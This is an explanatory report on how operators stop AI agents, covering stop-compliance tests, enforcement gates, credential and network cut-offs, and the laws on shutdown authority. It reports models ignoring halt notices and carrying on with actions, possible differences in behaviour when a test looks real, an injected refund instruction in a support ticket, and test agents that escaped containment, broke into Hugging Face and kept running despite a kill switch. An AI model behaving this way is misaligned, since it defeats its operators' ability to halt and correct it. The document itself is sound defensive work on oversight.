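### Whether training for compliance is enough

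A simpler answer to this theory is to train models to obey requests to stop. Current models may already have had such training, which would help explain why most of them nearly always stop when the request is signed. If so, the low failure rates are evidence that the training works, not that the theoretical argument is wrong.

It is less clear how far the training carries over to new situations. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Few of those goals would lead the agent to shut down in a new situation. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because models learn general ideas such as theft and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to honour one stop request should usually honour a similar one.

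Biyani and colleagues' results only partly support this. The models obeyed most requests across very different tasks, but changing the task raised Qwen's failure rate thirteenfold. When there was no signature, changing the wording had an even larger effect on Fable 5. Compliance appears to carry over to new situations less evenly than it would if the models had firmly grasped that they should stop when asked.

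The models may also have recognised that they were in a test. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test, with 1 meaning certain. The programming benchmarks averaged about 0.95 and 0.98, while SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Qwen and Kimi failed more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, DeepSeek failed less often, and four models never failed on SWE-chat. These results don't suggest that all models behave worse when a test looks real, but the settings differ in too many other ways to rule it out.

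The test program also blocked the commands that the models requested, so a model that chose to stop didn't end a running job. Every test began after the stop request had arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator not to press Stop, for example by reporting that the night's refunds all looked correct, would count as fully compliant.

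## Stopping an agent without its cooperation

An operator who can't rely on the model to obey can take away the agent's means to act. The table lists six ways to do this, starting inside the agent's software and moving outwards. The third column is inferred from how each stop works, not from measurements.

| Stop | What it needs | When it takes effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the harness loop | Control of the harness | Before the next model request or tool call | Tools already running; helpers with their own loops |
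| Kill the process group | Access to the agent's machine | Almost at once, or after a grace period | Work on other machines |
| Refuse effects at an external gate | Every effect must pass through the gate | At the next effect the agent attempts | Effects the gate has already released |
| Revoke credentials | A list of every key the run can use | At the next request, or when the key expires | Requests a service has already accepted |
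| Cut the network | Control of the agent's connections | At once, if the cut also closes open connections | Local work; requests a service has already accepted |
| Cut the link to the model | Control of every route to a model | Once the harness has run the calls it already holds | Running tools, scripts and scheduled jobs |

### Ending the loop and killing the processes

Munirathinam, whose halt notice many models ignored partway through a task, also tested a version that doesn't depend on the model. It uses an interceptor, a piece of code wrapped around the part of the harness that runs tools:

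1. The agent calls a tool, and the tool returns its output.
2. The interceptor searches the output for the fixed line that opens a halt notice.
3. If the line is there, the interceptor ends the loop. Otherwise the output goes to the model as usual.

The model never gets another turn, so it cannot continue. If the payments company added a halt notice to its reply about order 57, the refund agent's loop would end before the model could request another refund.

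Munirathinam ran the interceptor with six models from four vendors, using simulated tools.

| Condition | Trials | Stopped | Actions after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt notice, with interceptor | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Halt notice, model decides | 120 | 28 | 195 |
| No halt notice | 60 | 0 | Not applicable |

Munirathinam calls the 120 stops an "engineering validation" because they follow from how the program works. Once the interceptor finds the line, it ends the loop, whatever the model would have chosen. The 100% therefore doesn't measure the models' behaviour, unlike the 23% they achieved on their own. The trials did show that the code could handle six models' tool calls, including several calls in one reply. Repeating them would add little, because any remaining fault probably lies in a situation the trials didn't include. For example, a tool that never returns would give the interceptor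 no output to search.

That the interceptor raised no false alarms in 60 trials is also weak evidence, because the ordinary output in those trials contained no halt line. A real agent might open a log that quotes an old notice, and the interceptor could then end a run that should have continued. The interceptor also needs a way to tell the payments company's notice from one that a customer has copied into a return form. A digital signature would work better with the interceptor than with a model, because ordinary code can check the signature every time, while some models rarely do.

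The interceptor protects only the loop it surrounds. To end a command that is already running, the operator has to kill its process group by sending SIGTERM, waiting for a grace period and then sending SIGKILL. This takes only as long as the grace period, but it requires access to the machine, which a retailer that rents its agent as an online service may not have. It can also destroy information, because if the operator kills the harness along with the refund tool, no program is left to record the payment service's reply about order 58. It is better to end the tools first and the harness last, or to keep the harness's record on another machine.

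### A gate that every effect must pass

After finding that six frameworks let actions through during a pause or after a stop, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that decides whether each action may take effect. A tool must send SoundGate a request immediately before it acts, and it proceeds only if SoundGate returns "release". A parallel branch or leftover thread can keep running after a stop, but SoundGate won't release its actions, such as sending money.

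Each request to the gate contains the run's identifier, a key that names the action, such as "refund order 58", and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in the same run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it.
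4. If the action needs approval, it holds it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Cancellation takes precedence over approval, so if the operator cancels the run at 2:05 and a colleague clicks "Allow" at 2:06, the gate still blocks the refund. The gate cannot stop an action it released before the cancellation, as would be the case with order 58.

The protection against repeats depends on the key. In the tests, Khan named keys after the business action, so a resumed run produced the same key and the gate recognised the repeat. If the software makes a new key for each attempt, the gate treats a repeated refund as a new one and the retailer can pay twice. The gate never releases the same key twice in one run, which is why Khan describes mistakes with keys as failing safely, but this does little to help the retailer when the repeated refund has a new key. The opposite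 mistake, giving two different refunds the same key, is safer because the gate refuses the second and somebody will eventually notice the missing payment.

The gate also checks for repeats only within a single run. If the retailer cancels tonight's task and starts a new one tomorrow, the gate will release a second refund for order 58, so the retailer still needs a unique key that the payment service itself recognises.

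#### The condition that every effect goes through

All of the gate's guarantees depend on what Khan calls complete mediation, which means that the gate must approve every action with an outside effect before it runs. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool's actions run without approval.

Khan describes several ways to meet the condition. Developers can connect each tool by hand and run a program that searches the code for tools they missed. A stronger method is to have the operating system block the agent's tools from connecting to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect elsewhere, so the developer can discover the mistake before it causes a wrong payment, for example. In Khan's tests, the gate prevented the violations in all five Python frameworks under this kind of restriction. Effects that don't use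 the network, such as a change to a shared file, need separate restrictions.

#### What the gate costs and what Khan verified

When Khan repeated the 1,200 live LangGraph runs with the gate in place, no action got through during an approval pause.

Another test hid an instruction to issue a refund inside a customer's support ticket. Across 400 runs with four models, the agent followed the instruction in a way that triggered LangGraph's fault 121 times, and LangGraph issued all 121 refunds while the approval request was still open. The gate let none through, because it held every refund for approval and the test then rejected them. An employee who approves everything would have released them, since the gate didn't recognise the attack.

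In simulated customer-service tasks, the gate added about one millisecond to each action and refused no legitimate ones. That delay is negligible for an agent that issues one refund every six seconds. The gate could handle about 12,000 requests a second while saving its decisions to disk. The larger drawbacks are the wait for people to approve actions and the dependence on one more program. If the gate breaks down, every agent that needs its approval has to stop acting.

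Khan also used formal verification, which checks by mathematical proof or exhaustive search that a design can't break its rules. Software explored up to 75 million states of a model of the gate's decision rules, and a separate proof covered any number of runs and actions. This work exposed two real bugs, one of which let runs using the same key interfere with each other.

These proofs apply to a model of the gate, not to the program that the retailer would install. Khan compared the two by giving both the same 12 million operations and found no differences, but this doesn't prove that they always match. Like Khan's four clauses for frameworks, the verified rules don't require any action to go ahead. They also don't establish that an approval came from the operator, so the retailer has to ensure that separately.

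### Credentials, the network and the link to the model

How soon a revoked key stops working depends on how the service checks it. If the payment service checks every request with the key's issuer, the agent's next refund fails. But some services accept a temporary key, or token, until it expires and never check with the issuer, so revoking it has no effect before then.

Suppose the refund agent uses tokens that last 15 minutes and issues a refund every six seconds. If the operator blocks new tokens at a random moment, the current one has 7.5 minutes left on average, enough for 75 more refunds. The maximum is 150. With one-minute tokens, the average falls to five refunds and the maximum to ten. But the agent then has to renew its token every minute, so a short fault in the system that issues tokens would interrupt healthy runs.

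Cutting the network also blocks keys that nobody remembered to list, but it is less selective. Without a connection, the harness can't receive the late reply about order 58 or send its log to another machine, and any other agent on the same connection stops working. The retailer can limit the damage by running each agent in its own sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach, and by leaving the route to the log open.

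Cutting only the link to the model prevents new decisions but still lets the harness collect outstanding replies. This suits the refund agent, because the harness can still query the payment service for the status of order 58. However, the harness may already have a reply from the model containing five refund calls, which would take another 30 seconds to carry out. Many harnesses can also switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable, so the operator has to block every model the agent can use.

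A company that runs its own model could shut down the servers instead. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one machine won't stop them. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use.

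### Advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

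The NCSC tells organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately when someone detects or reports an incident, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the methods include cutting the agent's network access and its link to the infrastructure that runs its model. An agent with a 15-minute token that nobody can revoke early wouldn't meet the requirement to halt immediately unless the operator could block its actions some other way.

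Much of the advice is about what to do before anything goes wrong. In *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, Heaton (2026) explains that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions to acting entirely alone. Agents with more autonomy need stronger controls, and the organisation should not rely on the safety features built into the model.

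The NCSC also wants agents to run in a sandbox at all times. For the riskiest work, it recommends an environment with no outside connection, where staff have downloaded the necessary tools and information in advance, according to the technology news site DIGIT. That would suit an agent that analyses dangerous software. The refund agent couldn't work this way because it has to contact a payment service.

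Another recommendation is to make it easy for other organisations to trace an agent's activity to its owner. Hugging Face lacked the information to do this when it shut out OpenAI's test agents in July. If the refund agent identified itself clearly, the payments company could phone the retailer at 2 a.m. instead of having to choose between blocking the key and letting the refunds continue.

In May, the agency had already recommended using temporary credentials and removing any extra access once a task is finished, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

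Security firms claim that their products give similar control, but they have a commercial interest in saying so. Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* promotes an "air gap on demand", a quick way to disconnect systems when security software detects a misbehaving agent. It argues that by the time staff have reviewed an alert, the agent may have reached the company's backups. In Professional Security, Harshil Parikh of the security firm Checkmarx says that someone must be able to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting". *License to Kill*, from the market-research firm ABI Research, claims that OpenAI's agents kept exceeding their limits after the company revoked their access, and concludes that revoking access must be combined with containment.

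### What enforcement can't do

The best argument for enforcement is that it works the same way whichever model the agent uses. If the retailer switches models, it has to measure how often the new one obeys a request to stop, but a gate or a revoked key works as before.

One drawback is that even a well-designed gate can leave work half-finished. Suppose the refund agent marks an order as refunded in the retailer's database and then asks the gate to release the payment. If the operator cancels the run between these two steps, the gate correctly blocks the payment, but the database shows a refund that the customer never received. Khan's gate isn't designed to make such steps succeed or fail together, or to undo the earlier ones. If the agent paid first, a cancellation between the steps would leave the payment unrecorded, and a later run might repeat it. Somebody has to compare the order and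 payment records after any forced stop.

Enforcement also does nothing until somebody notices the problem. If refunds under $100 need no approval, the gate will release every wrong refund below that amount until the operator cancels the run. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned in August that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

Automatic stops can shorten the delay. OpenAI changed its response system after the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Axios, aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But serious faults are rare, so even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent runs a night, one of which is faulty. Its monitor catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On an average night, it flags 0.9 faulty runs and about 10 healthy ones, so only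 about 8% of its alarms are correct.

If every alarm killed a run, the company would end about 11 healthy runs for each faulty one it caught. It would do better to have the monitor start with a step that is easy to reverse, such as holding all of the run's further actions at the gate for approval. A person could then review the evidence and decide whether to kill the run. This works only if someone is available to decide quickly. Some faults could do too much damage during even a short wait, so OpenAI's focus on severe issues makes sense.

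The operator must also stop the right agent. If ten agents share one payment key, revoking it stops all ten. If the operator kills the wrong agent, the faulty one keeps sending money to customers. Giving each agent its own identity and key mostly solves this, but the retailer has to do so in advance.

An operator can force a stop only on systems it controls. The retailer can kill its own refund agent, but it can only send cancel requests to the fraud-check agent at another company and the payments company's worker.

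### A request, a deadline and then force

Operators can ask the agent to stop, wait for a fixed time and then force it to stop. Munirathinam recommends sending the halt notice first as a polite request and relying on enforcement to stop the agent. An agent that complies can leave its work tidy and report what it has done. Even if the agent doesn't comply, the notice leaves a record of which agent received the request and when.

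Whether to ask first depends on how much damage the agent can do while the operator waits. Let p be the chance that the agent obeys, d the deadline in seconds, h the harm it does per second if it carries on, and c the cost of cleaning up after a forced stop. Suppose an agent that obeys does so at once and leaves nothing to clean up. Forcing it immediately costs c. Asking first costs, on average, (1 − p)(hd + c), which is lower whenever

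(1 − p)hd < pc.

Suppose each wrong refund overpays a customer by $40, and cleaning up after a forced stop takes $30 of staff time. With a 30-second deadline, an agent that ignores the request issues five more refunds, costing $200, before it is stopped by force. Asking first is cheaper only if the agent obeys more than 87% of the time. In tests, only some models obey that often, so a retailer that hasn't tested its own agent should force the stop without asking first.

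A gate removes most of this dilemma. If it refuses new refunds from the moment the operator presses Stop, the harm during the wait is close to zero. Asking first is then better even if the agent seldom obeys. For the refund agent, the sequence could look like this:

| Time | What happens | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05:06 | The operator presses Stop, and the harness cancels the run at the gate | No refund from order 59 onwards, and no more emails |
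| 02:05:07 | The harness asks the agent and the email helper to stop and report, and sends a cancel request for order 58 | Each has until 02:05:36 to finish tidily |
| 02:05:12 | The payment service confirms the refund for order 58, and the harness records it | Nobody will pay order 58 again by mistake |
| 02:05:20 | The agent reports and stops, but the helper doesn't answer | One of the two has stopped cleanly |
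| 02:05:36 | The deadline passes, and the harness ends the helper's loop and sends SIGTERM to its process group | The helper's programs can still close their files |
| 02:05:41 | The harness sends SIGKILL to anything still running | No local process from the run remains |
| 02:05:42 | The operator revokes the run's keys and, if anything is still active, cuts its network connection | Work that the harness missed loses its access |

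Staff then use a separate key, which can read payment records but not issue refunds, to check which customers received the wrong amount.

The helper's emails must carry the refund run's identifier, or the gate can't match them to the cancelled run. The gate also blocks any cleanup that has an outside effect, such as releasing goods the agent had reserved for a customer. Staff have to do that cleanup as a new task with its own permission.

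Without a gate, the operator should revoke the payment key first, even though the harness may then be unable to check what happened to order 58. Five more wrong refunds would be worse than a few minutes of uncertainty about one. The operator should also revoke the key first if they suspect that an attacker is controlling the agent, because asking the agent to stop would only give the attacker more time.

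A half-finished move is the main danger when stopping the agent that moves the retailer's checkout to a new server. The operator should therefore give the agent a few minutes to finish the move or switch the old server back on, and force it to stop only if it does neither.

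## Who may stop an agent, and what the law requires

The ability to stop an agent and the authority to stop it often belong to different people. Ability means control over something the agent needs, while authority is a right to decide that the agent must stop, which can come from a law, a contract or a company's own rules. In the refund run, the payments company can block the retailer's key in seconds, but its contract may not allow it to hold up valid refunds. The retailer's finance director may have the authority to halt the run but no login for the operator's console.

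Perez separates four questions that any arrangement for stopping has to answer:

- What can someone stop, at which point, and how quickly?
- Who may stop it, under what conditions, and over whose objection?
- What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

Engineers can answer the first question, but the retailer's managers have to settle the others before 2 a.m. For example, they might decide that any operator who sees three refunds larger than the original payments may pause the run without first calling the finance department.

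### Missed stops and wrongful stops

An arrangement for stopping agents can fail because nobody stops a harmful agent or because somebody stops a useful one without good reason. Perez illustrates both with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Everyone there had the authority and ability to press the button, but this also means that anybody can press it for no reason, and a sudden halt can injure the people on the steps.

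How freely a company should let employees stop an agent depends on the cost of pausing it needlessly and the cost of letting a fault continue. The refund agent issues 600 refunds an hour. If a fault makes it overpay each one by $40, the retailer loses $24,000 an hour. Suppose that pausing the run for an hour while somebody checks costs $600 in delays, whether or not there is a fault. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 600 ÷ 24,000, or 2.5%. Because that threshold is so low, the retailer should let almost any employee pause the run. If an hour's pause cost $12,000 in lost sales, as it might for an agent that runs the online checkout, and a fault still cost $24,000 an hour, the threshold would rise to 50% and the decision would need someone who can judge the evidence.

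It makes sense to let many people pause an agent but only a few cancel or resume it. Cancelling is harder to reverse than pausing, and resuming a faulty run brings the harm back.

### What a stop call needs

Most of the calls described so far contain little more than a task's identifier. A call and the system that receives it need five things to determine who may stop what.

| Part | Example from the refund run | What can go wrong without it |
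|---|---|---|
| Authenticated caller | The night operator, signed in under her own name | Anyone who can reach the console can stop the run |
| Scope | Tonight's refunds and their emails, but not delivery notices | The stop also halts the delivery department's work |
| Reason | "Refunds are larger than the original payments" | Morning staff assume that someone only wanted to free up a server |
| Record | Who asked, when, why and what happened, stored where the agent can't change it | Nobody can establish whether the stop was justified or whether it worked |
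| Rule for resuming | The finance manager, once the price list is correct | A colleague sees "paused" and presses Resume |

Authentication establishes who the caller is, but the system must separately check whether that caller may stop this particular task. Perez warns that people can hijack a system that obeys any plausible request as easily as they can halt it. He argues that both checks should run independently of the agent, which should not decide whether a valid command applies to it. That rules out leaving signature checks to the model, as in the tests where one model seldom performed them.

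The signed part of a stop message also has to include the task's identifier and an expiry time. Otherwise, an attacker could copy last week's stop message and send it again, and the signature would still be genuine.

MCP shows how hard the second check can be. It dropped its task list because a server may be unable to tell which tasks belong to which caller. Such a server also can't check whether the person cancelling a task has any right to it, so it may have to accept every request that contains a valid task ID. Someone who finds an ID in a log file could then cancel the retailer's refunds. Making IDs hard to guess helps keep strangers out, but it doesn't help once an ID has leaked.

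The server can fix part of this by saving the account that created each task and comparing it with the account that sends the cancel request. But the retailer's harness may use a single account for everything it sends to the payments company. Requests from the night operator, a junior colleague and the faulty agent itself would then all reach the server under the same account, so the retailer has to check who made the request before it leaves the retailer's own system.

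Resuming needs its own rule because several people may have stopped the same run for different reasons. Suppose the operator pauses the refunds because the amounts are wrong, and the payments company's fraud team also asks for a pause because it suspects a stolen key. Correcting the amounts doesn't resolve the fraud team's concern. The harness should therefore record each pause as a separate hold and restart only when someone entitled to lift each hold has done so. Maintenance crews follow a similar rule when each worker puts a padlock on a machine's power switch, and the machine can't start until all of them have removed their locks.

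In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, a far wider stop than the order required. The company objected that nobody had shown any harm. The order had been prompted by a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic trained a filter against that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Perez points out that no statute required this orderly return.

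### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He took 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it.

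| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. In 340, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126.

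That result is less relevant to agents than it looks. Among the 35 cases involving systems that act over many steps with little supervision, technology was missing in 30 and authority in only five. Even these cases are a poor guide to the refund agent, because 15 of the 30 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The figures suggest that a law giving officials the power to stop agents won't achieve much unless someone also builds the technology to stop them, but six cases can't support a firm conclusion.

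Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident in the first round of coding, without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most incidents fall into the "no stop" group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second.

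Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the ones about agents and physical harm himself. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder cases, and changed five, so two models can make the same mistake. No measure of agreement exists for the split between missing authority and missing technology, and that split depends heavily on Perez's rule of counting deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is that no software can reliably screen such content would move many of them into the other group.

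The database exaggerates the share of incidents without a stop, because an operator who halts an agent before it does damage rarely makes the news. Perez's 80% describes harms that people reported, so it doesn't measure how often Stop buttons fail.

### The laws in force

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. Only three of those deal with a system that is already running, and none of the seven specifies who may allow a system to restart. The forty include 13 similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make the proportion seven out of 28.

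The table compares the three laws that cover running systems with the two American proposals that have attracted most attention.

| Measure | Who may stop the system or order a stop | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The person overseeing the system; its user must also suspend it in some cases | The overseer judges it necessary, or the user has reason to think it poses a risk | Law, but these duties don't apply yet |
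| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers; government agencies | After a serious incident | In force |
| AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a defined incident | In committee |
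| California's recommendations | State officials | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | Drafted as bills but not passed |

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a Stop button. The company that supplies a high-risk system must build it so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The Act doesn't define a safe state. A business that uses the system must assign people to oversee it and, under Article 26(5), suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed. The authorities can order a system off the market or have its use disabled, but they may not operate the stop button themselves.

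These duties are not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk even then, because issuing shop refunds isn't one of the listed uses.

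The Act also divides responsibility in a way that could delay stopping a system. When something goes wrong, the user must inform the supplier and the authorities, and the supplier must inform its distributors and customers. Perez observes that these rules set the order in which companies notify one another but not the order in which they act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The Act treats a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system as the supplier, so the legal duty can move to a company that doesn't control the model.

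### The American proposals

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

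After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A company that received an order would have to do the following:

1. Preserve the model and the records of its activity.
2. Notify users, as far as practicable.
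3. Confirm that it has carried out the order.

The department would then check the confirmation by audit, inspection or a review of the records. This procedure is stronger than the cancel calls in MCP and A2A, whose replies can arrive while the work continues. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect meanwhile, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill has no rule on when the system may restart.

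Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

In September, Senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance a related bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked him (Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome is weak evidence of how a vote would go. A vote didn't seem imminent, however, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had found no timetable for one on any of three AI bills then before Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects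 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects both parties to be interested next year, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

California is moving faster. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order telling officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. The order didn't itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

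The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect first. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to show they can shut their models down. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration has drafted the bills and wants them passed before he leaves office. The state does not have this power yet, as legislators do not return until 7 December.

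Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that Anthropic has been lobbying for, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model's release, and a federal judge would have to agree first. The House bill and California's plan let officials act first and defend the decision afterwards, which reduces the risk of missing a necessary stop. Requiring a judge's agreement first makes a wrongful stop less likely and may be reasonable for a release planned months ahead, but it is too slow for an agent that is already causing damage.

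### The Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI traced them to its own test four days later, according to Perez. Hugging Face had the authority and the ability to shut intruders out of its servers, but it had no authority or control over the agents themselves.

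A standard stop call wouldn't have helped Hugging Face directly, because Hugging Face had no task ID and no address to send the call to. If each request had carried a verifiable label with the responsible company's name and a contact address, Hugging Face could have alerted OpenAI on the first day. But an agent that is breaking into a server may remove its label or use other people's accounts. The label would have to come from a part of the network that the agent can't alter, and these agents had already escaped the environment meant to contain them.

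Hugging Face's message also couldn't have been a command. If any company could halt another's agents by reporting an attack, a dishonest competitor could do so. A sensible rule would let outsiders report a problem, require the agents' owner to investigate quickly, and leave the power to stop the agents with the owner.

The call would have been most useful inside OpenAI. One request covering the whole experiment, with a block on starting new agents, could have ended the run once staff knew about the attack. It would still have needed enforcement. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI agent didn't respond to a kill switch and kept running until somebody stopped it by hand. No call could have detected the attack or reversed the damage.

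The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach either. Its definition of an incident excludes red-teaming and other structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began during a test with an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, so it might still not cover an unreleased model.

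A service that wants to keep agents out can also go to court. Perez expects disputes about blocking agents to start from older American cases about automated visitors. In 2000 eBay won an order against a company whose program kept collecting its listings despite attempts to block it. Three years later, California's Supreme Court limited that kind of claim to communications that damage a computer or impair how it works. LinkedIn needed more than five years to get a permanent order against a firm that copied its users' profiles. Courts can settle who had the right to exclude whom, but they are too slow for an operator who needs to stop an agent immediately.

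### Whether any official standard names a stop call

Neither Article 14 nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies a message format, a set of task states or a conformance test. A supplier could meet the wording of Article 14 with a button on a screen, a command or a written procedure, as long as it brings the system to a safe halt.

The general standards in Perez's survey are also vague about stopping. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, suggests having a plan for returning to an earlier version and a way to turn features off. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. Both are voluntary, and neither provision, as Perez describes them, defines a common call or a way to test one.

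More specific rules could come from elsewhere. The EU leaves much of the AI Act's technical detail to harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Perez's survey doesn't cover those standards or NIST's agent-specific work, so it can't show that no official body is working on a stop interface. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Under California's plan, licensed independent organisations would turn the state's safety standards into tests. Either the bill or the plan could lead to a conformance test for stopping, though neither requires one.

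### Should the law require a common call?

Supporters of a legal requirement can point to the people harmed when an agent doesn't stop properly. The retailer's customers never agreed to deal with its refund agent and can't inspect the Stop button. A business that buys an agent can ask for tests, but a small one has little power to insist on them. With a common call, an inspector could run the same test on every product instead of learning each one's controls.

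A requirement would also help where several companies run parts of the same job. The retailer, the payments company and the fraud-check company each control one part, and no existing law requires them to help one another stop. Perez compares this situation with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Security firms and internet registries cooperated voluntarily, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

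Agent protocols are changing too quickly for a law to specify their details. MCP's rule that a server must mark a task as "cancelled" before replying lasted only eight months. A law that had copied the rule would have forced companies to keep reporting tasks as cancelled while the work could still be running.

A common call could also let an attacker who stole the right credentials halt many companies' agents at once, which would be serious if those agents ran deliveries or hospital bookings. Strong authentication reduces this risk, but it can delay an emergency stop if the person on duty can't sign in.

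The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that a power to switch models off works fully only when the vendor hosts the model. Nobody can recall a model whose files are already public, and systems abroad may be out of reach. This is a strong argument against relying on model shutdowns but a weaker one against stop calls for agents, because a retailer that downloads a public model still runs its own harness and can add a working stop to it. Criminals who download the model won't add one, even if the law requires it.

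Much of the disagreement is about what to require. A law could specify a result and leave the message format to standards bodies. For example, it could require that no new payment goes out after a set number of seconds, that the operator receives a list of effects nobody has yet confirmed, and that an independent tester checks both. Such a rule would still apply if the protocol changed, and a company couldn't satisfy it just by returning a well-formed acknowledgement. Testing it would cost more than testing a message format, so lawmakers would have to decide which agents are dangerous enough to justify the expense. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exclude the retailer and probably most other businesses that run agents.

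Those businesses can write similar terms into their contracts. Perez recommends a plan, agreed before an agent starts work, that binds every company that would have to help stop it. The retailer's plan could name the people who may ask the payments company to halt refunds and give a phone number that someone answers at night. It could also set a deadline for confirming that the refunds have stopped, and require both companies to agree before refunds resume.
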